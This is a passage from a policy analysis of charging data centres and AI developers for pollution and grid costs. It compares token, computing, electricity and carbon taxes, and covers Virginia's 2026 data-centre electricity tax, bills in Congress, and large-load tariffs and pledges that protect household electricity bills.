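| 10-cent tax per chip-hour, per job | 2.5 cents | 8 cents |

The percentage tax falls more heavily on the cleaner chip. The hourly tax correctly charges the dirtier chip more here, but only because both chips draw the same power. Neither tax depends on where that power comes from.

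Large companies could avoid a tax on purchases of computing by owning their data centres. At a rate of 5 per cent, a developer that rents $1 billion of computing a year would pay $50 million, while Google would pay nothing for computing in its own data centres. The tax would therefore favour the biggest companies and push others to merge with their suppliers. Faivre and Cen propose taxing in-house computing too. Because in-house computing has no sale price, that tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit, such as a chip-hour. The government would then need to inspect every data centre, which would be harder than reading the electricity meter.

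### Electricity

Under an electricity tax, the data-centre operator pays tax on each kilowatt-hour it uses. The tax covers training, paid and free use of models, idle machines and cooling, regardless of who owns the building. It gives the operator a reason to cool its servers efficiently. If the operator passes the tax on to the developer, the developer also has a reason to make its models more efficient.

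Faivre and Cen see it as a disadvantage that developers, deployers and users would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. That matters if legislators want to make a particular company liable, but the higher prices would still affect all three groups. A more practical difficulty is deciding which electricity use counts as AI. Running a search engine, for example, can also produce data for training a model. Taxing all data-centre electricity avoids this difficulty and is fair as far as pollution goes, because a kilowatt-hour does the same harm whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system.

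The main weakness of an electricity tax is that it taxes clean and dirty power at the same rate, so it rewards using less power but not switching from gas to wind.

### Carbon

A carbon price charges whoever burns the fuel for each tonne of carbon dioxide released. At $190 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 1 kg per kWh would owe 19 cents for each kWh, a gas plant that emits 0.4 kg would owe 7.6 cents, and a wind farm would owe nothing. Utilities would run coal plants less and have more reason to build wind farms. The charge on their remaining emissions would raise the price of electricity, so operators, developers and deployers would also have a reason to use less of it.

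| | Tokens | Computing | Electricity | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government counts | Tokens read and written | Server time or its price | Kilowatt-hours | Tonnes, from fuel burned |
| Who owes the charge | Customer | Buyer of computing | Data-centre operator | Power-plant owner |
| What changes most | Length of prompts and agent sessions | Amount of computing rented | Efficiency of chips, cooling and models | Source of the power |
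| What it misses | Training, in-house use, source of power | In-house computing, source of power | Source of power | Local air pollution, water, grid costs |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Run an open model privately | Own the data centre | Build elsewhere | Buy power from places without a carbon price |

The argument for a general carbon price, with no special rule for AI, is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks. Governments would not need to define AI, and fuel is easier to track than tokens. The charge would also apply to emissions from outside data centres, which make up more than 99 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

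A carbon charge on AI alone could fail to cut emissions. Suppose a hydroelectric dam and a gas plant each generate 1 TWh a year, and a data centre and an aluminium smelter each use 1 TWh. If only the data centre has to pay for carbon, it can contract for the dam's output, leaving the gas power to the smelter. The data centre then owes nothing, and the gas plant still emits 400,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. If both customers face the same carbon price, they gain nothing overall by swapping suppliers and can save only by using less power or replacing the gas plant.

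### What Europe's carbon price already adds

The European Union has had a carbon price since 2005. Under its emissions trading system, power plants and heavy industry must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit. Companies buy and sell these allowances, and the EU limits the total number and lowers that limit over time.

A gas plant that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh needs carbon allowances worth 3 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour it sells, assuming a price of €75 a tonne, which is typical of recent years. In most European wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in each period sets the price for every seller. When that is a gas plant, the price of all electricity in the market includes the 3 cents, including wind power. If gas set the price all year, a data centre with a constant load of 500 megawatts would pay about €130 million a year for carbon through its power bill.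 It would pay much less in Sweden, where most electricity comes from hydropower and nuclear power.

The system also covers a data centre with its own large gas turbines. It generally applies to any site whose fuel-burning equipment has a total heat input above 20 megawatts, which several gas turbines can easily exceed.

Because EU emissions allowances are limited, cuts elsewhere must largely offset the extra emissions from powering a new European data centre. An additional EU carbon tax on AI would mostly free up allowances for other companies, although a reserve that cancels some surplus allowances complicates this. The allowance price is roughly half of the $190 estimate of the damage, and the best way to correct this is to tighten the limit for every industry.

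### Where a carbon price falls short

The United States has no federal carbon price. California, Washington and a group of eastern states charge power plants for their carbon emissions, but plants in most other states pay nothing. A general carbon price may be the best policy but may not help someone living beside a gas turbine in Mississippi. Until Congress passes one, the realistic choice in most states is between a less accurate charge and no charge.

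Even a perfect carbon price would not cover nitrogen oxides, water use or the cost of new power lines, so these local harms need their own charges or limits.

Another criticism comes from law and political economy, a school of legal scholarship that studies how law distributes wealth and power. If governments agreed on a minimum carbon price for AI, no country could attract data centres by charging less, but Microsoft could pay that price far more easily than a start-up in Manila. Wealthy companies and their customers could carry on as before, and poorer countries might have little say in setting the price. Relying on a carbon price also assumes that a company may build a data centre as long as it pays, even though the people living nearby may think it should not be built at all.

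A lower minimum carbon price for poorer countries would partly meet the first complaint, and sharing the revenue with them would also help. In 2021, International Monetary Fund staff proposed general carbon price floors of $25, $50 and $75 a tonne, depending on a country's level of development. The complaint about who decides is stronger, because no price can resolve it. Faivre and Cen likewise warn that a company may treat a tax as a moral licence to keep doing harm, and think this matters most where money cannot repair the damage. These are good reasons to keep planning rules and pollution limits alongside a carbon price, but weak reasons to have no price, since letting companies emit for free also transfers wealth from the people harmed to the companies and their customers.

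### Virginia taxes the kilowatt-hour

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other US state, was the first state to tax their electricity use. The tax was a compromise in a dispute over the state's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. According to Virginia LCV, an environmental campaign group, the state Senate wanted to end the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to make companies meet environmental standards to receive it. After months of deadlock, legislators did neither and taxed electricity use instead. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* credits Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tem, with driving the push for a tax. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) reports that the governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed the budget containing the tax on 30 June 2026.

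The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), an item in the budget, charges operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. It covers all data centres except those that mainly provide internet access or communication services. Where several companies share a building, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. Power generated on site is also taxed, and whoever is responsible for the generation must report the amount and pay. For power from a supplier, the tax appears as a separate line on the bill, which should make it easier for a landlord to pass on to tenants.

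A data centre with a constant load of 500 megawatts uses 4.38 billion kWh a year and owes about $48 million in tax. If its electricity emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the tax is equivalent to $27.50 a tonne, about a seventh of the $190 estimate. The combined climate and local air damage from Virginia's data centres is 9.3 cents per kWh by Muller's figures, and the tax covers about 12 per cent of that.

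The average does not show the tax's main fault. The table compares the tax with a carbon charge of $27.50 a tonne, which would cost the same as the tax for gas power, and with a carbon charge equal to the climate damage. The table includes only emissions from generating the power.

| Source of power | Carbon dioxide per kWh | Virginia's tax per kWh | Charge at $27.50 a tonne | Charge at $190 a tonne |
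|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.0 kg | 1.1 cents | 2.75 cents | 19 cents |
| Gas | 0.4 kg | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents | 7.6 cents |
| Wind or solar | 0 | 1.1 cents | 0 | 0 |

Under Virginia's power tax, a company that put solar panels beside its data centre would pay the same as one that burned gas there. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, a note for the data-centre research firm Uptime Institute, adds that the rate does not vary by location or time of day. An operator therefore saves no tax by moving work to hours when the grid has spare power. He concludes that the tax appears to be a way to raise revenue. It does reward efficiency, since cutting a data centre's load by a steady megawatt saves about $96,000 a year.

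Legislators had more direct options. They dropped proposals to limit data centres' air pollution and to make developers build their own carbon-free power sources, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*.

Virginia also continues to subsidise the equipment that uses the electricity, through a tax exemption. Donnellan cites official figures, based on companies' own reports, that put the exemption's value at $1.94 billion in the 2025 financial year on purchases of $33.2 billion, or 5.8 cents per dollar spent. At that rate, a company that filled a 100-megawatt data centre with $2 billion of servers would save about $117 million. The electricity tax would cost it about $17 million over the full two years if the data centre ran at 90 per cent of its maximum load.

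### What the refund does to the incentive

Virginia keeps at most $600 million of the tax each year. It puts anything above that, less administrative costs, into a fund. The following year, it returns the money to operators, without interest, in proportion to the tax each paid. The tax raises $600 million when data centres use about 54.5 TWh in a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts.

Below that level, an extra kilowatt-hour costs an operator 1.1 cents. Above it, the industry's total bill stays at $600 million however much electricity it uses, and each operator in effect pays its share of that sum. The table excludes administrative costs.

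| Electricity used by Virginia's data centres in a year | Tax collected | Refunds | Average tax per kWh after refunds | Net bill for a constant 500 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 TWh | $495 million | None | 1.1 cents | $48 million |
| 54.5 TWh | $600 million | None | 1.1 cents | $48 million |
| 75 TWh | $825 million | $225 million | 0.8 cents | $35 million |
| 100 TWh | $1,100 million | $500 million | 0.6 cents | $26 million |

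The average tax on each kilowatt-hour therefore falls as the industry's pollution rises, the opposite of what a corrective tax should do. Operators still have an incentive to save electricity, because one that uses less pays a smaller share of the bill. At 75 TWh of total use, a small operator saves about 0.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it avoids using. An operator with 30 per cent of the state's total use saves only 0.56 cents, because cutting its use also shrinks the pool of refunds it draws from. If every operator's use grows at the same rate, none pays more tax.

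The tax will probably reach its $600 million annual cap soon. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which explains the version that budget negotiators agreed, estimated that the tax would raise the full amount each year. Muller's figures imply that Virginia's data centres used roughly 47 TWh in 2025, so growth of about 15 per cent would reach the cap. To limit its revenue without weakening the incentive to save electricity, the state could refund operators according to something they cannot change, such as their electricity use in 2025. Each extra kilowatt-hour would then always add 1.1 cents in tax.

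So far, the tax has produced more evidence about budgets than about pollution. The first payment, for July and August, was due in September 2026. Royal Examiner's *Balancing Optimism and Caution, Spanberger Says Virginia’s Revenues Grew $2.1 Billion* (2026) reports that Spanberger's administration was still working from the $600 million projection in a speech that August. A comment quoted in NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers* points out that the cap limits what the state keeps, not what it collects, so one early benefit is that total collections should show how much electricity Virginia's data centres use. A state study of the equipment exemption is due in December 2026, and legislators could renegotiate the whole deal in 2027.

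### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed an environmental charge on AI or data centres. The proposal closest to a carbon price is the Clean Cloud Act, which Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in April 2025. It would have the Environmental Protection Agency set an emissions standard for the electricity that data centres and cryptocurrency mines use. The standard would be based on the regional grid and tighten by 11 per cent a year. Operators would pay a fee on emissions above the standard, starting at $20 a tonne and rising each year by $10 plus inflation.

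The fee would reward clean power, which Virginia's tax does not, but it would start small. If the standard were 0.3 kg per kWh and a data centre's electricity emitted 0.4 kg, the fee would apply only to the excess 0.1 kg and come to 0.2 cents per kWh. It would grow as the standard tightened and the rate rose. Because the fee would apply only to data centres and cryptocurrency mines, an operator could also reduce it by taking clean power from other customers, as in the example of the dam. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

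The other plans are less closely tied to pollution. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use, according to Faivre and Cen, who thank her office for comments on their paper. Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap, AI for America, proposes that technology companies contribute to an AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for infrastructure, environmental repairs and help for workers. Unless the contributions depended on emissions, the fund would help pay for damage without giving companies a reason to cause less of it. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. It would spread the gains from AI more widely, but a company would owe the same whether it used coal or wind power.

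Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but a process called budget reconciliation allows tax and spending measures to pass with a simple majority. A plain tax on electricity or carbon would fit that process more easily than the Clean Cloud Act's emissions standard, though it would still need a majority in the House and the president's signature.

### Would data centres simply move?

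If one state taxes data centres, companies can build in another. Economists call this leakage, and Faivre and Cen consider it a serious risk for charges on AI because computing can move between states or countries. The taxing state could lose jobs and revenue while total pollution stayed the same or rose.

At Virginia's rate, the tax alone is unlikely to make many companies move. If the $2 billion of servers in the earlier example last five years, they cost $400 million a year. Electricity at 7 cents per kWh adds about $55 million and the tax adds $8.7 million, so the tax raises the total by about 2 per cent. The exemption on the servers is worth far more than that, and losing access to it could make a move expensive. But a charge equal to the full damage, 9.3 cents per kWh, would more than double the data centre's spending on electricity and give companies good reason to look elsewhere.

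Whether leakage is harmful depends on where the work goes. By Muller's estimates, moving a kilowatt-hour of computing from Virginia to Oregon reduces environmental damage by 2.7 cents, while moving it to Iowa adds 5.9 cents. A tax in Virginia alone would give companies the same incentive to move work to either state.

Coordination is the most direct remedy, and some neighbouring countries are already making similar changes without a formal agreement. Donnellan reports that Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity-tax rates for data centres, and that Finland was due to move them to its general rate in July 2026. An operator trying to avoid the tax in one Nordic country therefore has fewer places to move.

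Governments could also tax AI services where customers use them, since customers are less likely to move than servers. The EU does something similar for goods by charging importers of steel, cement and some other products for the carbon emitted in making them. It has no such charge for AI services, so a Paris company whose questions go to a data centre in Virginia pays no European carbon price on the electricity. An accurate border charge would depend on how much energy each answer used and where, which developers do not disclose. Until they do, the charge would have to rely on default emissions values, with a lower rate for companies that could prove their emissions were smaller.

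### Paying twice for the same tonne

The objection to double taxation is strong in Europe, where the price of gas power already includes 3 euro cents per kWh for climate damage. An electricity tax for the same damage would have to leave out that amount. Likewise, a country that taxed both a data centre's electricity and the tokens it produced should deduct the electricity tax from the developer's token tax.

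Several charges already overlap in Virginia. The new tax comes on top of an existing one of $875 per million kWh, or about 0.09 cents per kWh, according to *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, a post on the opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion. Another post on the blog, *Assembly To Data Centers*, says large power users will also pay in full for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the carbon market for power plants in the eastern states. Allowances at $25 a tonne would add about 1 cent per kWh to the cost of gas power.

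Together, the three charges come to about 2.2 cents, less than a quarter of the estimated damage of 9.3 cents, so data centres that run on Virginia's ordinary grid power are not overpaying for pollution. Those that pay for new solar or wind power may be overpaying, because they owe 1.1 cents per kWh for electricity that emits almost nothing. Exempting new clean power would fix this, if the operator could show that the supply would not have existed otherwise.

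### Who should get the money?

Virginia puts its share of the tax in the general fund and reserves none of it for power lines, cleaner generation or lower electricity bills. Residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, who breathe exhaust from Virginia's backup generators, have no claim to the revenue.

Faivre and Cen suggest spending the revenue from such taxes on grid and water improvements, relief for households with higher bills, or staff to regulate AI. Reserving the money by law would make these uses more certain but also make it harder to move the money when needs change. Refunds to affected residents are easiest to justify as equal payments. Lower electricity rates would also compensate residents but would encourage them to use more power.

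Revenue can also give a government a reason to want more of the thing it taxes. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, wrote in October that Virginia's tax was helping to reduce premiums for 200,000 people, and that the state could gain an interest in having more data centres built. This risk lasts only until collections reach the $600 million cap, because after that another data centre brings the state no more money from this tax.

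The cap is a clumsy protection because it also lowers the price of polluting. A corrective tax should raise less money as companies pollute less, so it is safer to spend the revenue on one-time projects, such as a power line, than on health insurance that people will need every year.

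## Can electricity rates make data centres pay for the grid they need?

In the United States, who pays for a new power line depends mainly on the rates that utilities propose and state regulators approve. A tax on carbon or electricity raises money for the government, but it does not determine who pays for the line.

### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

A regulated utility adds up the cost of building and running its system, including an allowed profit, and proposes rates that will bring in that amount. It groups customers into classes, such as households, small businesses and factories, and divides the total among them. The utility divides fuel costs mostly by how many kilowatt-hours each class uses. It divides the cost of plants and lines mostly by each class's share of demand at the busiest hours, because it has to build enough equipment to meet that peak.

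Suppose a small utility's plants and lines cost $100 million a year. At the busiest hour, its 200,000 households draw 600 megawatts and its businesses draw 400, so households pay 60 per cent of the cost, or $300 each. Then a data centre opens and draws a steady 250 megawatts, a fifth of the new peak. If the utility has enough spare equipment, the data centre pays a fifth of the existing cost and everyone else pays less. If the utility needs a new plant and line costing $60 million a year, the data centre still pays only a fifth of the total, or $32 million, and the other customers together pay $28 million more than before.

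| Case | Cost of plants and lines per year | Data centre pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $100 million | | $300 |
| Spare equipment is enough | $100 million | $20 million | $240 |
| New equipment, everyone shares the cost | $160 million | $32 million | $384 |
| New equipment, data centre pays for it | $160 million | $60 million | $300 |
| New equipment, data centre never opens | $160 million | Nothing | $480 |

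Households lose most when the utility builds for a customer who never arrives. Their share would fall from $300 back to $240 if the data centre paid for the new equipment and a fifth of the old. But Harder (2026) explains in *Who pays for the AI power boom?* that, for transmission lines, federal rules have long let most large users pay for either the new equipment or a share of the old, not both.

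A data centre might also avoid the need for the new plant by using less electricity at the busiest hours. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that 76 gigawatts of spare capacity could become available on the American grid if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times. That is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. Making these cuts would be technically difficult, and owners of expensive chips dislike leaving them idle, but high rates at peak times give them a reason to try.

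### When a higher price is just a higher price

Data centres can also raise other people's bills by competing for scarce power, even if the utility shifts no costs onto them. Suppose a region's existing customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, and new demand pushes the market price from $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour. Those customers pay $1 billion more, which goes to the owners of power plants. Economists call this kind of price rise a pecuniary externality, and many would leave it alone because the customers' loss is matched by the plant owners' gain, and the prospect of higher revenue encourages companies to build more plants.

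Shifting costs onto other customers through the way rates are set does more damage, because it encourages waste. Suppose a company can choose between two sites for a data centre. The first needs a new $200 million power line, while the second needs no new line but has land that costs $50 million more. If the utility's other customers will pay for the line, the company will choose the first site, leaving society $150 million worse off than if it had chosen the second. If the company had to pay for the line itself, it would choose the second site.

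Scarcity and cost shifting are hard to separate in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners bid for payments to keep their plants available in future years, and it uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. The auction price rose by 833 per cent between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, to about $270 per megawatt per day, and by another 22 per cent the year after. For a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak, the first increase would add about $22 a month if the utility passed it all on.

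The consultancy Charles River Associates attributes part of the increase to forecasts of data-centre demand, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. PJM's rules charge every customer in a zone the same capacity price, so a utility cannot assign the extra cost to the data centres. To the extent that the forecasts are right, the increase reflects ordinary scarcity. But if they include data centres that nobody will build, customers pay for capacity that nobody needs while the companies that filed the speculative requests pay nothing towards it, which is much closer to shifting a cost onto others.

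### What has happened to household bills

Until recently, places with many data centres did not have unusually large increases in electricity prices. Ostrovsky reports that a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory linked growth in a state's electricity use to lower average retail prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power. This is probably because more customers shared the cost of the same equipment, as in the second row of the table.

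The link between data centres and lower average electricity prices is weaker evidence that households pay less than it looks. Companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may attract data centres as well as result from them. The average can also fall without anybody's bill going down. If households buy 10 TWh at 16 cents per kWh and a data centre then buys another 10 TWh at 8 cents, the average price drops to 12 cents, but the households still pay 16 cents.

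Charles River Associates found that residential rates had, on average, roughly kept pace with inflation over the past five years. It attributed the largest increases mainly to wildfire spending in California and volatile wholesale markets in the Northeast. A trade group for utilities, which profit from building equipment for data centres, paid for the analysis, but the analysis still treats PJM as an exception. Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no power plants and pass capacity costs straight on to customers, had the largest residential rate increases in the country in the year to October 2025, at 18.4 and 17.5 per cent. Customers of Dominion Energy, in Virginia, saw little change even though the capacity price in their zone rose by 798 per cent. Dominion owns power plants, so it receives the capacity price as well as paying it.

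In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor, cited by Ostrovsky, attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Data centres therefore added at most 19 percentage points, and prices would have risen by at least 57 per cent without them. Wholesale power is only part of a household bill. If it made up 40 per cent, data centres would have added at most about 8 per cent to the bill.

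Some industry observers blame the price increase on PJM's forecasts instead of data centres' actual use of power. They point to Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and where prices rose in line with the national average. This is some evidence for their view, though Texas differs from PJM in other ways, such as how easily companies can build power plants. The two explanations also overlap, because a forecast may be too high partly because data-centre companies have asked for more power than they will use. Households pay either way, but better forecasts would correct only the forecasting errors, and high actual use would still require more supply or less demand.

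### How a large-load tariff works

Data centres and other large new customers are too big for the ordinary electricity rules. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* that Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80 per cent of its new demand in North Carolina. Utilities and regulators have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contracts for very big users. Power Magazine counted 66 such tariffs and service rules across 34 states in November 2025, of which regulators had approved 36.

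A typical contract has four main parts, illustrated here with the data centre in the table. The data centre reserves 250 megawatts, and the rate for that capacity is $60 million a year, the full cost of the new plant and line.

- **Minimum payment.** The data centre pays for at least 85 per cent of what it reserved, or $51 million a year, even if it uses only half. Without a minimum, it would pay $30 million and leave the other customers to find the rest.
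- **Contract length.** The obligation lasts 12 years, so the company promises at least $612 million in total.
- **Exit fee.** If the company leaves after five years, it still owes seven years of minimum payments, or $357 million. The fee might cover all of that or only a few years of it.
- **Collateral.** An exit fee is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt. The utility therefore asks for a deposit, a bank guarantee or a promise from a richer parent company. Collateral worth two years of minimum payments would secure $102 million of the $357 million.

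AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the data centres around Columbus, told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres, according to Faivre and Cen. The next month, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility's new data centre customers above 25 megawatts. They must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

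The clearest result so far is a drop in data centres' requests for power from AEP Ohio, from about 30 gigawatts before the tariff to about 13 gigawatts once companies had to commit money. Some of the missing projects may have gone to other states. But developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, and a utility that built for all of those requests would leave its other customers paying for capacity nobody used. The tariff may therefore have protected households most by filtering out requests that were never serious. It is too early to tell how much it has affected their bills.

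Faivre and Cen note that critics find the protection flawed, and it does leave risks with other customers. A utility may spread the cost of a power line over 40 years. If a data centre leaves after 12, other customers may have to cover the remaining 28 years of payments unless a new customer takes its place. The tariff can recover the cost of lines and substations, but it cannot change the capacity price that all AEP Ohio customers pay through PJM, because AEP Ohio delivers power and does not generate it.

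### Seven companies and a promise

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The American Public Power Association lists three promises that protect other customers. The companies will build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" power supplies that at least match their needs, and they will pay for every grid upgrade their data centres require. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for the power and equipment "whether they use the electricity or not". This last promise resembles AEP Ohio's minimum payment but doesn't specify a percentage or number of years.

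Nobody can enforce the pledge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* says the pledge ensures that households will not pay, but Power Magazine found no penalties, independent audit or method for deciding whether a company has covered its costs in the announcement. Companies and utilities can easily disagree about what those costs are. If a new line serves a data centre and also makes a nearby town's supply more reliable, the data centre might reasonably offer to pay for half of the line or all of it.

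A company's promise to cover its electricity costs is much more useful when a regulator writes it into a rate. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would pay rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. It has backed a "Very Large Customer" rate, proposed by the utility We Energies in Wisconsin, that would keep those costs off household bills. If the regulator approves such a rate, Microsoft will have to pay it even if it abandons the pledge.

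Anthropic did not sign the pledge, but it published its own commitment in February 2026. The company promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to obtain enough new generation to match their use. It went further than the pledge by also promising to compensate for any increase in electricity prices that its demand causes until that generation is running. Many economists would not ask it to pay for scarcity in this way, and large-load tariffs generally leave this cost out. The amount will be hard to calculate, because someone has to estimate what the price would have been without Anthropic's demand. The company has also acknowledged that it is still working out how to deal with the computing it rents from others.

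Some companies claim they are already reducing other customers' bills. Amazon's agreement with the Indiana utility NIPSCO is supposed to save customers about $1 billion over 15 years, and Meta puts the savings from its Louisiana operations at $650 million, also over 15 years. These projections depend on what the utilities would otherwise have built and on the data centres staying open. But the example of the utility with spare equipment shows that savings are possible when a large customer pays more than the cost of serving it.

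### From a suggestion to a federal rule

Congress considered two approaches in 2026. One, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have required state regulators to consider a standard that makes data centres pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines they need, but regulators could have rejected it. The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). Two weeks later, the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favour, short of the 60 votes the bill needed, as Boudreaux (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*. Most Democrats voted against it because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

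The Ratepayer Protection Act originally covered any project with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, and Microsoft and Google endorsed that version. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a House committee then narrowed the bill to data centres alone, which pleased steelmakers. The data-centre industry's trade group objected that households would still be exposed to the cost of serving other large users. The group has a point, since a power line costs the same whether it leads to a data centre or a steelworks. A rule based on the size of the load would be fairer and would avoid arguments about what counts as a data centre.

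The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act goes further by directing federal regulators to make large data centres cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centres separately. Most of the act's nearly 500 pages deal with speeding up permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House followed on 1 December, by 249 to 176, and sent it to President Trump, who had pledged to sign it (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

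The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, says data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. If they use 400 TWh a year, near the low end of one forecast for 2030, the $55 billion comes to about 1.4 cents per kWh. That is a substantial contribution to the grid, but none of it is for climate and local air damage, which Muller's figures imply is 9.8 cents for an average kilowatt-hour, about seven times as much.

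### Paying for the grid but not the pollution

A company can keep its promises to other electricity customers and still harm people who live downwind. If it builds a gas plant beside its data centre and runs the plant at a constant 500 megawatts, it has brought its own supply, as the pledge requires, and needs few grid upgrades, so household bills may not rise. But the plant emits about 1.75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a tonne, that does about $333 million of climate damage, none of which the company pays for where there is no carbon price.

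Several companies are doing something similar. Oracle, one of the signatories, has hired a supplier to provide 2.3 gigawatts of gas generators at sites in Texas, where a new grid connection can take an estimated five to seven years. xAI signed the pledge a month before the NAACP sued it over its turbines in Southaven. The research organisation EPRI expects American companies to add between 6.6 and 13.7 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year until 2030 under current policies, compared with a recent average of 5.7.

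Rules about grid costs could even encourage this. A company that finds a large-load tariff too expensive, or doesn't want to commit for 12 years, has more reason to generate its own power. Minimum payments also weaken the reward for efficiency. If the data centre in the example cut its demand from 250 to 150 megawatts, it would still pay for 212.5 megawatts of grid capacity. It would save on fuel but have a good reason to use the spare capacity for more computing. These side effects are probably worth accepting to protect households, but they show why a grid charge cannot also serve as a pollution charge.

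The new federal permitting law could raise or lower emissions. Wind and solar farms often need long power lines to reach cities, and faster permits will help get those lines built. But the law also speeds up approval of gas pipelines. Allie Rosenbluth of the campaign group Oil Change International, quoted by Edwards, says it "creates a backdoor for fossil fuels to enter the grid through data centers". Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the law's sponsors, also proposed the Clean Cloud Act, which would have charged data centres for emissions, but the permitting law contains no equivalent fee.

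A clean-supply tariff closes part of the gap. The data centre and the utility choose a new low-carbon plant, the utility signs a long contract for its output, and the data centre pays any extra cost over ordinary supply. In Nevada, Google and the utility NV Energy designed such a rate for electricity from a new geothermal plant, which can run day and night. In Wisconsin, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers are developing solar power and batteries through the local utility's parent company, for a site that will serve OpenAI. The project pays for them under a special rate meant to protect other customers.

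If the clean power costs 3 cents more per kWh, a data centre with a constant load of 500 megawatts pays an extra $131 million a year. Without a special rate, the utility might have to spread that cost over all its customers or refuse to buy the power. The tariff lets companies buy new clean electricity without passing the extra cost on to other customers, but it doesn't give them a reason to buy it. If gas power causes 7.6 cents of climate damage per kWh, the clean power is worth its extra cost to society, but a company that owes nothing for the damage still saves $131 million a year by choosing gas.

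In places without a carbon price, regulators could make the clean option compulsory for new data centres. That would be cruder than charging for each tonne emitted, because companies would face the same requirement whether clean power cost 1 cent more or 10. It also would not affect a data centre that generates all its own electricity, because it would not be the utility's customer. Only a charge on the fuel it burns or a limit on its turbines' emissions would affect that data centre.

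## Could the price of using a model reflect its environmental cost?

A developer could add the cost of environmental damage to its prices without waiting for a government to act. The effect would depend on how large that cost is relative to current prices, and on whether the person who sees the price can do anything to reduce the damage.

### What customers pay now

Businesses mostly pay for models by the token, at separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the rates for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work: $8 per million fresh input tokens, 20 cents per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached tokens cost 40 cents per million, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each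 also sell a small model at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, one-eightieth of the larger models' rates.

Customers can pay less by waiting and more for speed. OpenAI halves its GPT-6 Astra prices for non-urgent jobs sent through its Batch and Flex services, and doubles them for its fast mode. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch work.

Most individuals use AI models through free plans or monthly subscriptions. In an economic model from the Toulouse School of Economics, subscriptions are a menu of token budgets, and customers' choices reveal how much they expect to use. Requests within the budget cost nothing extra, but OpenAI deducts fewer credits for its smaller models, so subscribers near their limit have a reason to use them. Google gives free users Hydrogen, its smallest Gemini 4 model, which also runs the AI features in its search engine.

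### Why price is a poor guide to energy

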